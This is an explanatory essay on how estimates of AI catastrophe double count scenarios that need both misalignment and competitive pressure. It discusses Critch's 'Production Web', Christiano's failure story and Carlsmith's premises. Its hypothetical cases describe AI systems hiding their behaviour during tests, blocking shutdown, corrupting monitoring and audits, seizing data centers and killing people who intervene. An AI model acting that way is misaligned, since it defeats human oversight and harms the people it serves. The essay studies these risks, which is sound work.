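# Double counting between misalignment and competition in estimates of AI catastrophe

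## Why one catastrophe can be counted under two causes

Researchers, forecasters and survey respondents have estimated the probability that advanced AI will cause a disaster from which humanity never recovers. Some estimates cover every route to disaster. Others cover a single cause, such as AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, or a race among companies and governments that leaves too little time for caution. These single-cause estimates are hard to compare or add up because one disaster can have both causes. If one researcher counts it as a failure of the AI system and another counts it as a result of the race, adding their estimates double counts it.

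An invented case shows how one catastrophe can be counted twice. A company has trained an AI system to run purchasing, scheduling and payments for other businesses. In final tests, the system twice concealed what it was doing, and the engineers ask for six more months to find out why. A rival plans to release a comparable system within weeks. The directors expect to lose most of their customers if they wait, so they release their system now. It works well for a year, and ports, banks and power companies come to depend on it. Then it starts diverting resources for its own ends and blocks every attempt to switch it off, and people never regain control.

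An engineer would say that the catastrophe happened because the system had the wrong goals, and an economist would say that it happened because the company was in a race it could not risk losing. Both are right. The engineer is describing a property of the system and the economist a reason for deploying it, and the two can occur together. This catastrophe needed both, since a trustworthy system would have done its job even if released in a hurry, and we can suppose that six more months of testing would have exposed the untrustworthy one. Each factor therefore passes what lawyers call the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it.

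An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in describing it as extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, which means nearly the same thing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, and notes that disempowered humans could survive and even prosper. The invented case would therefore qualify even if nobody died. "Catastrophic" without "existential" usually refers to less severe harm. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies it to harms on the scale of several million deaths.

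Misalignment means an AI system pursues something other than what its developers, owners or users intend. It requires neither consciousness nor malice. Competitive pressure is the expectation of losing to rivals, which pushes firms or states to deploy AI faster, or with less oversight, than they otherwise would. Structural risk comes from incentives and relations among many actors rather than from one faulty system or one malicious user. Competitive risk is the part of structural risk that comes from competitive pressure.

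### Where the categories come from

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided AI's dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that this scheme tends to pick out only the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes people's incentives and how those incentives change what people do with the technology. Their historical example is the European railroad system before the First World War, whose interlocking schedules, on one prominent reading, forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilization. The trains may have helped to bring about the war even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them.

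The perspectives lead to different remedies. Someone worried about misuse would try to change the malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents would want a more careful engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe begin the structural analysis by assuming that changing one person's behavior will often have little effect on the level of risk. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

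They also describe a real event that fits more than one heading. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off, because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The missing brake is a fact about the car, and the rivalry helps to explain why it was missing. ("Accident" is a wider term than misalignment, since it also covers plain malfunctions, but the overlap with competition arises in the same way.)

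Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is mainly a way of looking at risk, and that both accidents and misuse can have structural causes. They conclude that if structure is only a way of looking at risk, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because any risk can be examined for structural causes. One can still ask how much incentives matter to a particular risk. They also allow a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided that whoever uses it says so and accepts that its boundaries are vague.

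The word "accident" is also vague. In a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), one reader took the post to mean that much of the danger might come from negligence, which would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw no such gap, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The rushed release in the invented case could be given any of these labels, depending on how much the speaker blames the directors.

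*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of risk. Malicious use covers people who deliberately cause harm with AI. The AI race covers competition that leads nations and companies to act unsafely. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and weak safety practices, and rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control.

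"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" defines the AI race in a way that already overlaps with misalignment, since it includes competition that compels actors to "deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to AIs". An unsafe AI deployed under that pressure can become a rogue AI a year later. The chapter on rogue AIs bases its argument about power-seeking systems partly on the premise that imperfectly controlled systems may still be attractive to deploy, and it lists competitive pressure among the reasons. The paper also describes hypothetical military leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman weapons because they see a 99 percent chance of losing a war without them. If control then fails, the catastrophe belongs under both headings. The invented case does too, and a strict reader could add organizational risk, since the directors overruled their engineers.

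Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the overlap near the end of their paper, where they describe a race that, together with poor organizational safety, shortens the time available to learn how to control AI and ends in a loss of control. The overlap was not a problem for their purposes because they were not dividing a probability among causes. They chose sources "that warrant intervention", asked what could go wrong, and remark that some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise wanted to direct attention, in their case to collective norms and institutions and to the social scientists and historians whom AI policy had neglected.

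A taxonomy can cover every harm and still not separate misalignment from competition. *TASRA* (2023) uses a decision tree meant to include every large-scale harm from AI. It acknowledges that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be complete. To help find new risks or helpful interventions, it sorts harms by who is accountable. Its story of a "production web" of automated companies, filed under diffusion of responsibility, involves a good deal of both misalignment and competition. Competitive pressure leads people to hand control to the companies' software, and the companies turn out to pursue objectives at odds with human survival.

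Other authors classify competition differently. CeSIA's *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but acknowledges that misaligned objectives and unforeseen effects on global systems can be hard to tell apart in a single case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has similar main headings but covers race dynamics in a separate section, alongside accidents and indifference. Chin, after reviewing many such lists, calls their coverage and categories "fairly subjective" and prefers to describe each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and whether one or several systems are involved. Under this approach, a risk can have several descriptions, and no one has to choose among them.

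Part of the confusion comes from the word "risk". Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. The taxonomies mostly list causes, which can overlap. But someone who writes "misalignment risk is 12%" is using "risk" to mean a probability, and readers can add such probabilities only if no catastrophe is counted in more than one of them.

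### The same overlap in numbers

The figures below are invented and cover only two causes, misalignment and competitive pressure. A catastrophe "needs" a cause if it would not have happened without that cause (the but-for test).

| Outcome | Probability | Share in the misalignment estimate | Share in the competition estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that needs misalignment only | 4% | 4% | none |
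| Catastrophe that needs competitive pressure only | 3% | none | 3% |
| Catastrophe that needs both | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Any catastrophe | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| No catastrophe | 85% | none | none |

For the misalignment-only row, think of a story that Hendrycks and colleagues tell about a company that tests its system at length and releases it in good faith. The system has learned to behave well under testing and turns on people later. No rival hurries the company along. The competition-only row could hold what Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, calls value erosion, in which competition shapes the future so strongly that humanity ends up powerless although it never explicitly loses control to AI systems. The 8% belongs to mixed scenarios such as the invented case, which need both factors. (A catastrophe that either factor would have produced alone passes the but-for test for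 neither, and the example assumes that there are none.)

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 15%, made up of 4% from misalignment alone, 3% from competition alone, and 8% from both causes together. An analyst who studies misalignment reports 12% (4% plus 8%), and another who studies competition reports 11% (3% plus 8%). Both estimates are correct, but a reader who adds them gets 23% because the 8% is counted twice.

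Events are disjoint if they cannot both happen, and only the probabilities of disjoint events can be added to get the chance that one of them happens. The misalignment-only and competition-only rows are disjoint, so the chance of a catastrophe that needs exactly one of the factors is 4% plus 3%, or 7%. The events behind the analysts' two figures are not disjoint, because a mixed scenario belongs to both. The union of several events is the event that at least one of them happens. Here the union is any catastrophe at all, and its probability of 15% is the total the reader wanted.

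A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. The probability of a catastrophe that needs competitive pressure is 11%, and catastrophes that also need misalignment account for 8 of those 11 percentage points. So if a catastrophe that needs competitive pressure happens, the probability that it also needed misalignment is 8/11, or about 73%. Without that information, the probability of a catastrophe that needs misalignment is 12%. Two events are dependent when learning that one happens changes the probability of the other. Here the probability rises from 12% instead of staying the same, so the events are positively dependent, or loosely speaking, correlated.

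Disjoint events are not independent. If a misalignment-only catastrophe happens, the chance of a competition-only one falls from 3% to zero.

### Overlap is a different problem from shared causes

Double counting occurs when two sub-estimates include the same scenario. People often confuse this with two separate scenarios becoming more likely for the same reason. Suppose relations between two powerful states get worse. Each may rush to deploy AI systems that it does not trust, and one of those systems may seize control. Or the systems may work as intended and help each state locate the other's nuclear forces, until one state strikes first for fear of losing the ability to strike back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss this nuclear danger as a case where AI could raise the risk of war without any accident or obvious misuse. Rivalry makes both scenarios more likely, but they are still different scenarios,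 so adding their probabilities does not count anything twice.

Adding the two probabilities gives the correct total even though both depend on how fierce the race is. Suppose a fierce race and a mild one are equally likely. In a fierce race, the mixed catastrophe has a probability of 14% and the competition-only catastrophe 5%. In a mild race, the figures are 2% and 1%. These average to the 8% and 3% in the table, which add up to 11%. The chance of one or the other is 19% in a fierce race and 3% in a mild one, which also averages to 11%. The shared cause does matter for other purposes, such as working out how much to change both estimates on news that the race has become fiercer.

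Double counting can also happen when the two causes are unrelated. Whether a system is misaligned might depend on an obscure technical difficulty, and whether its owners feel pressed to release it might depend on that year's stock market. A catastrophe that requires both misalignment and pressure to release would still appear in both sub-estimates.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the pathways to catastrophe as distinct but interacting, and they want anyone who makes a claim about overall risk to consider alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities first. Other authors use wording that suggests the risks can be added. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to "multiple credible independent catastrophic risks" and argues that aligning AGI would not resolve them. "Independent" here seems to mean that removing one danger would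 leave the others in place. It can hardly mean statistically independent, since the paper presents these risks as downsides of the same race. Risks can be independent in the first sense and still share scenarios, so the word alone does not justify adding their probabilities.

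## Deciding whether a mixed scenario is a misalignment failure or a competition failure

The "production web" story that TASRA classifies under diffusion of responsibility first appeared in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In the comments, Andrew Critch, a researcher interested in reducing race dynamics between companies and nations that develop AI, argued with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about whether the machines in the story are misaligned. Because they were discussing the same fictional events, their exchange helps show what the choice of label depends on.

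### The Production Web

The story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software, which studies a company's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can automate almost their whole job by letting the software direct their staff. The software spreads through nearly every industry, and companies that hold back start to fall behind competitors and feel pressure to automate too.

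Mostly automated companies then begin trading with one another in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything, and together these companies form a "production web" that can operate without input from outside companies. One company in the web develops an engineering version of the software that can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

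An observer could loosely describe each company as maximizing production in its industry, but its true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the boom. People get plenty of cheap goods. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. The courts offer little help because the legal standard is consumer welfare, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans go extinct.

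Critch gives three more versions. In one, the software takes over engineers' jobs before managers'. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep the companies' business, and countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. The last starts with online organizations that trade in a new digital currency, and it unfolds much faster. All end in extinction. He calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same end whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce keeps events moving toward the same end.

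Critch then offers two explanations of the extinction. In the first, many agents each played a significant part, though none was mainly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure created processes that gradually pushed humans out. He considers the two explanations compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are. One remedy, based on the first explanation, is to make sure that every agent strongly prefers to avoid human extinction. Another, based on the second, is to ease the pressure and find more cooperative ways to do business. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

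### The argument over the board's check-ins

Christiano agreed that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as it could. But he thought the middle of the story left something out, because he could not see how the shareholders would lose everything. They invested to get dividends they could spend, and they also want to stay alive. If food and oxygen were running short, a company that worked for them would put as much effort into securing those as into securing electricity, and its automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. None of this happens in the story, so Christiano concluded that the individual systems are misaligned, and he took the passage about opaque objectives as an explicit statement of this.

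Critch replied with an episode missing from the original story. At first the automated chief executive meets the board for "alignment check-ins", where the directors give it input that keeps its decisions closer to what they want. Then the directors notice that the meetings are making the company sluggish and uncompetitive, and they increasingly tell the software to act without them, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop, which Critch attributes partly to antitrust law. He considers this a failure of bargaining among companies. The software followed its instructions, and the directors gave those instructions because of what other companies were doing.

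Christiano was not persuaded. He argued that a system is a paradigm case of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while drifting further from what the owner really wants. He said the same of a system that takes its owner's property and will not return it on request, if the only way to prevent this is a daily check that slows the system down. He would expect exactly this behavior if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies deployed existing machine learning systems anyway.

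Christiano also doubted that competition alone could do so much damage. Critch had argued that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to beat entities that care about things such as family life. Christiano replied that if the average saving rate is 99% and yours is 95%, he estimated your share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his argument.) Keeping humans safe and comfortable would take only a small share of such an economy. Critch agreed that the share needed would be tiny in the long run, but he expected ruthlessness to bring an advantage early on. He imagined two rival cultures, both trying to preserve human values, in which a faction inside one comes to favor efficiency above everything. That culture pulls ahead, and the other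 has to tolerate a similar faction to keep up.

So part of the disagreement is empirical and concerns how much a company or country loses by looking after people. If it loses very little, competitive pressure can do little harm while AI systems are aligned. But owners facing a large loss at the wrong moment may give up control of systems that would have served them well under supervision.

### Alignment as yes-or-no or as a degree

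Critch thought that another part of the disagreement came from the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to him to be using it for a yes-or-no property, whereas he meant a degree, or the process of raising that degree. He objected to rounding a high degree of alignment up to perfection. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, not 1. Suppose that each of a company's automated decisions has a 99.99% chance of being acceptable to its owners, independently of the others. The owners would almost certainly object to at least one of a million decisions, and a company that makes decisions faster would reach an objectionable one sooner.

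Christiano was willing to describe alignment in degrees, although he thought it messier than a single scale. He still called the systems in the story "very misaligned", because they could do something much better for their owners, they know it, and they do not care. The two men therefore disagree less than Critch's diagnosis suggests, but how an analyst classifies the check-in episode can still depend on their disagreement.

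Suppose alignment is measured on a 100-point scale, with invented scores. The automated chief executive scores 95 while the check-ins continue and 80 after they stop, and companies run by software that scores below 90 eventually destroy what humans need to live. One analyst calls any system aligned if it scores 90 or more. She concludes that the software was aligned until competition led the board to cancel the check-ins, so competition caused the misalignment. Another analyst requires a score of 99. He concludes that the software was misaligned from its first day and that competition only removed the check-ins that restrained it. A third analyst, who reports only scores, can say that competition lowered the score by 15 points, but she still has to choose a cutoff before she can count the catastrophe among those that require misalignment.

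Another participant in the discussion suggested that the right label depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a single team can do them in a couple of days, the software starts out only slightly misaligned, which supports Critch. If they take a large part of the human time and effort that went into training the software, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems become more capable, and that Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but thinks companies will eventually find even easy ones too slow.

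According to a further comment, this means that if check-ins stay manageable, people might remain safe through constant vigilance, with good monitoring, strong institutions and less pressure to cut corners. The commenter saw a counterexample in one of Christiano's own stories, in which society tries this and it works only for a while.

### A second story with the emphasis reversed

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), machine learning systems take over factories, shipping, investment and weapons design. Humans soon cannot follow what these systems are doing, so they judge the systems by results. In some early frauds, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the communications that would reveal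 it.

People respond by penalizing any trick they discover and by adding more sensors, audits and cameras. The fixes work for years. But what the machines learn is to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong, even in hindsight, and other machines increasingly design and build the sensors. Eventually machines corrupt the whole reporting system at once. They seize data centers, replace the data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. ("Outer" in the title refers to the aim that the training rewards. The machines pursue that aim faithfully, but it is not what people want.)

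Competition appears throughout this story too. The American defense establishment's top priority is to keep the boom moving as fast as China's, since falling even a few years behind might make the country irrelevant. For a while humans understand enough to shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance. Regulators prefer safety rules that don't reduce competitiveness. Christiano made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he did not offer the story as his main forecast.

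When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. No machine in the story is trying to help humans but failing because of how it interacts with the others. Yet he also said that people could have avoided the outcome by learning how to build aligned systems, by foreseeing the danger and making deals to avoid it, or by having a sufficiently competent world government. He added that one could pick out the lack of any one of these as a cause, and that he didn't highlight any of them in his story.

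Rohin Shah drafted a comment on both stories for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research that he created. He found them quite similar, although Critch had framed his as a failure of human coordination and Christiano had framed his, in the title, as a failure of alignment. Shah thought that neither story would seem very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe. Critch replied that he agreed.

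Shah's comment is close to the but-for test but a little weaker, because a catastrophe that has become implausible could still happen. On this reading, both stories belong in the "needs both" row of the four-cell example. Christiano and Critch reached a similar conclusion in their own exchange. Christiano observed that every bad outcome in the Production Web seems to require some compromise on the alignment of individual systems. Critch described the problem as "failing to cooperate on alignment", which takes skill at both cooperation and alignment to solve, and Christiano thought they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about where more research would help most.

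During the discussion, Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing each other to weaken their control over AI, until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about 3% to a single system or group taking over the world. A reader might treat the 10% as competitive risk and add it to someone else's estimate of misalignment risk. If Christiano is right, most of that 10% requires systems that fail their owners, so the reader would be counting those scenarios twice.

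### Five rules for choosing a label

An analyst classifying the Production Web could apply any of the rules below. Some produce a single label, and the but-for test can produce several.

| Rule | Label for the Production Web | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First cause: use the factor that came earliest | Competition, if the check-in episode is part of the story | Boards cancel the meetings to keep up with rivals, and the software drifts afterwards |
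| Last cause: use the factor closest to the harm | Misalignment | Software with objectives at odds with human survival uses up land, water and oxygen |
| But-for test: use every factor the outcome needed | Both | Aligned software would have protected its owners, and boards under less pressure would have kept control |
| Main driver: use the factor that mattered most | Disputed | Critch sees competition behind every version, and Christiano ties the danger to how misaligned the systems are |
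| Cheapest remedy: use the factor that people can fix most easily | Disputed | Christiano would work on aligning individual systems, and Critch would work on bargaining among companies |

Looking for the first cause suits policymakers who want to act early, while there are still many ways to change course. But the causal chain has no clear starting point. In the original post, developers tune the software's opaque objectives near the beginning of the boom, so one could date the misalignment before most of the damage from competition. One could also go back further and ask why the boards were unable to agree, which leads to antitrust law. Almost any AI catastrophe can be traced to human institutions if one looks back far enough.

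An accident investigator or engineer first needs to know the last cause, because it identifies the system that did the harm and the point at which someone could have stopped it. But classifying scenarios by their last cause has the same fault that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found in the division between accidents and misuse, which tends to single out the final step. When an AI system seizes control or destroys what people need, the last cause is the system's own behavior, however strongly competition pushed people to deploy it. Under this rule, the only competition failures are cases such as a nuclear war between rivals whose systems all worked as intended.

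An analyst can use the but-for test to identify mixed scenarios and to estimate how much risk would disappear if people completely fixed one factor and left the other alone. In the four-cell example, this gives the two overlapping estimates, 12% for misalignment and 11% for competition.

The result of the test depends on what the analyst imagines removing. Suppose one company in the Production Web had perfectly aligned software. The other companies would still have exhausted the oxygen, so that company's misaligned software fails the test, and the same reasoning applies to every other company. Misalignment passes only if the analyst removes it from the whole web. The same is true of competition, since one board that kept its check-ins would probably have lost business to the rest. This result follows from Critch's idea of a robust process, in which changing who does what leaves the ending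 the same. Anyone basing an estimate on the test therefore has to specify whether they are removing one faulty system or all of them.

When people call a scenario "really" a coordination problem, they often mean that failure to coordinate was its main driver. Labeling each scenario by its main driver is convenient for a database or chart that allows only one label, and it resembles the category that Clarke and Whittlestone allow for risks in which structural causes are especially important. But it requires a way to measure importance. If the catastrophe needed both factors, removing either one would have prevented it, so the but-for test cannot show which mattered more. Critch mentioned the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors, as one way to define what an outcome is mostly due to.

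Asking which remedy would be easiest is a sensible way to allocate a research budget. Critch argued that an additional capable researcher would do more good working on bargaining than on alignment, since large technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told. Christiano expected work on aligning individual systems to be the easier way to make progress. Shah leaned toward alignment for technical research, but thought the choice mattered less than the researcher's own interest in the topic. But the rule is an unstable way to classify scenarios. A breakthrough in alignment next year could make alignment the easier remedy and so move the Production Web from competition to misalignment, even though the story would be the same.

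Two analysts with identical beliefs can also appear to disagree because they use different rules. If competition comes first and misalignment last in every mixed scenario of the four-cell example, an analyst who labels scenarios by their last cause reports 12% for misalignment and 3% for competition, while one who uses the first cause reports 4% and 11%. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 15%, because each analyst gives every scenario exactly one label. But a reader who adds the first analyst's 12% for misalignment to the second's 11% for competition gets 23%. Adding the smaller figure from each report gives 7%, which leaves out the mixed scenarios.

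Applying the but-for test and reporting the mixed scenarios separately, as in the four-cell example, makes probability estimates most informative. A reader who prefers another rule can then reassign the 8% in that example without guessing its size.

### When every system obeys its owner

So far the individual systems have at least arguably been misaligned. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence even without such misalignment. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than by its citizens' labor, has little incentive to keep those citizens represented. AI could also give the state unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, which might make it harder for people to organize against the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be global and permanent,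 and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it.

A world of obedient AI systems contains no misalignment in the sense defined earlier. Gradual disempowerment in such a world would go in the row for catastrophes that need only competition, provided that competitive pressure drives it. It may not, because a government that no longer depends on its citizens could neglect them even if it had no rivals. That risk would be structural but not competitive, and the four-cell example has no row for it.

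The best reply to this argument predates the paper and comes from Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion of Critch's post in 2021. He argued that superhuman AI advisers aligned with their users would warn presidents and company directors that unrestrained competition was going to kill everyone, including them. Shulman noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion and China one of more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He compared their motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other. He still saw competition as the main reason anyone would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

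*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique of the paper, argues similarly. It finds the paper useful for showing how structural and competitive forces contribute to threats from misalignment and concentrated power, which makes gradual disempowerment less of a separate category. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since humans can be selfish and incompetent, and aligned AI might handle complex problems better and even increase people's effective control. Finally, it asks why people could not deal with these problems as they emerge, unlike an AI takeover, which may become apparent only when it is too late.

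One objection is that honest advice can be wrong. Another commenter on Critch's post described military AI systems that are mostly aligned with their governments but bad at predicting conflict. Each system recommends automatic retaliation in good faith, the leaders accept the advice, and a war follows that nobody can stop in time. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that forecast so badly. The commenter thought they might if the systems had done well in other fields and competition left little time for testing. Bad forecasting is a lack of skill, so this catastrophe could happen without misalignment and would count as an accident with a competitive cause.

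David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic, answered the argument about warnings more directly in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks humans would lose control even if every AI system did exactly what people told it to. People can see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate to stop it, as they have with world wars. Governments are also unlikely to let citizens have AI systems powerful enough to organize a coup or an effective protest, and would keep the most capable ones for themselves, so the citizens with the most to lose would get their advice from the weakest systems.

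One response to the critique distinguishes between government systems that serve the state and those that serve particular people, such as a president. If the systems serve the state, officials might end up approving whatever they decide, leaving no human with real power. If they serve particular people, they could turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. The systems are aligned in both cases, even though most people may have lost all influence.

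A third answer involves misalignment again. A system that does what its user wants might offer to build a successor that it estimates has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A user who is afraid of losing to a rival may accept. The first system was aligned and gave a fair warning, but if the successor turns out to be misaligned and causes a catastrophe, the catastrophe needed both misalignment and competition. As in the check-in episode, where the software may warn the board and the board proceeds anyway, an honest warning doesn't help if the people who receive it can't act on it without losing too much.

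The classification also depends on how terms are defined. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claimed that corrigibility would solve exactly this problem, but warned that the claim does not hold for Christiano's sense of the word. Researchers define corrigibility in different ways, but roughly, a corrigible system leaves people able to correct it or switch it off. The meaning of "aligned" varies too. In a narrow sense, an aligned system carries out its owner's instructions. In a broader sense, it also tells the owner what those instructions will lead to and helps the owner avoid outcomes they would regret.

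To classify a case of gradual disempowerment, an analyst therefore has to choose one of these senses and judge whether broadly aligned systems would have prevented the loss. Suppose 2 of the 3 percentage points in the competition-only row of the four-cell example come from gradual disempowerment by systems that follow instructions but never warn anyone. Under the narrow sense, the estimates stay at 12% for misalignment and 11% for competition. Under the broad sense, the systems are misaligned. If Shulman is right that warnings would have worked, the 2 points move to the row for catastrophes that need both causes, and the misalignment estimate rises to 14%. If Duvenaud is right that people would have heard the warnings and still failed to coordinate, the 2 points stay in the competition-only row. The competition estimate stays at 11% and the total at 15% in every case.

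## Comparing estimates that draw the boundary in different places

Published estimates differ in more than what their authors mean by "aligned", and authors often explain their definitions far from the number, in a footnote or an opening caveat. Before comparing two estimates, a reader needs to find the event that each one describes. Five questions will usually do it:

1. Which outcome does the number cover: extinction, any permanent loss of human control, or lesser disasters too?
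2. By what date would the outcome have to happen?
3. Does the number assume that something else happens first, such as the invention of a very capable system?
4. Which causes does it include?
5. Does it include mixed scenarios, which need both misalignment and competitive pressure?

Several of these questions came up in a forum thread, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, was asking for comments on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), his long analysis of the risk from misaligned AI. One critic, Rob Bensinger, then at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted a 2017 estimate by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. It put the chance of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within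 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger noted that this covers severe catastrophes as well as existential ones. A range for existential catastrophe alone would have to be the same or lower.

Bensinger's own estimate shows how much conditions can matter. He put the probability that AI would bring about an existential catastrophe above 95% if two conditions held. The first was that the earliest AI systems able to match top human thinkers in at least two unrelated hard sciences would be about as opaque as GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The second was that nothing would have upended the world order by then. He noted that Carlsmith was evaluating a different proposition. He thought both conditions likely but gave no figure. If he gave an 80% chance that both would hold, his overall estimate would be at least 76% (0.8 × 0.95). If he gave a 50% chance, it could be as low as 48%.

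The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. Someone who agrees with the title but expects a permanent worldwide ban on building such AI could still put the overall risk close to zero.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith gives enough detail to answer most of the five questions. He considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would allow them to do. He worries that problems with such a system's objectives might lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

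His argument has six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than systems that would not, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
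| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without saying how much each premise had changed. He asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% (0.1% in the draft) to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. A gap of two or three percentage points between his figure and someone else's is therefore weak evidence that they disagree.

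Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe, which he, like Ord, defines by how much of civilization's potential it destroys. He needs the last premise because the AI systems in charge might conceivably create a good future. Anyone who counts humanity's permanent loss of power as an existential catastrophe in itself can drop that premise, which raises the product to 5.4%. The estimate covers the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith says a later date would raise it.

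The 5% estimate is unconditional, but a reader can calculate conditional versions from the premises. If APS systems become feasible, the probability of catastrophe is about 8%. If there are also strong incentives to build them, it is about 10%. Someone who saw these three figures in separate articles might take them for the views of three people, though they all follow from the same beliefs.

In a footnote, Carlsmith excludes scenarios that do not center on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI systems that empower the wrong people, or misalignment that leads to catastrophe without any power-seeking. His 5% estimate therefore excludes a war between states whose AI systems all work as intended, as well as gradual disempowerment by obedient systems. It would include Christiano's story, in which machines seize data centers and fill them with false good news. The Production Web is harder to place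 because the answer depends on whether the companies' growing hold on land, water and factories counts as seeking power.

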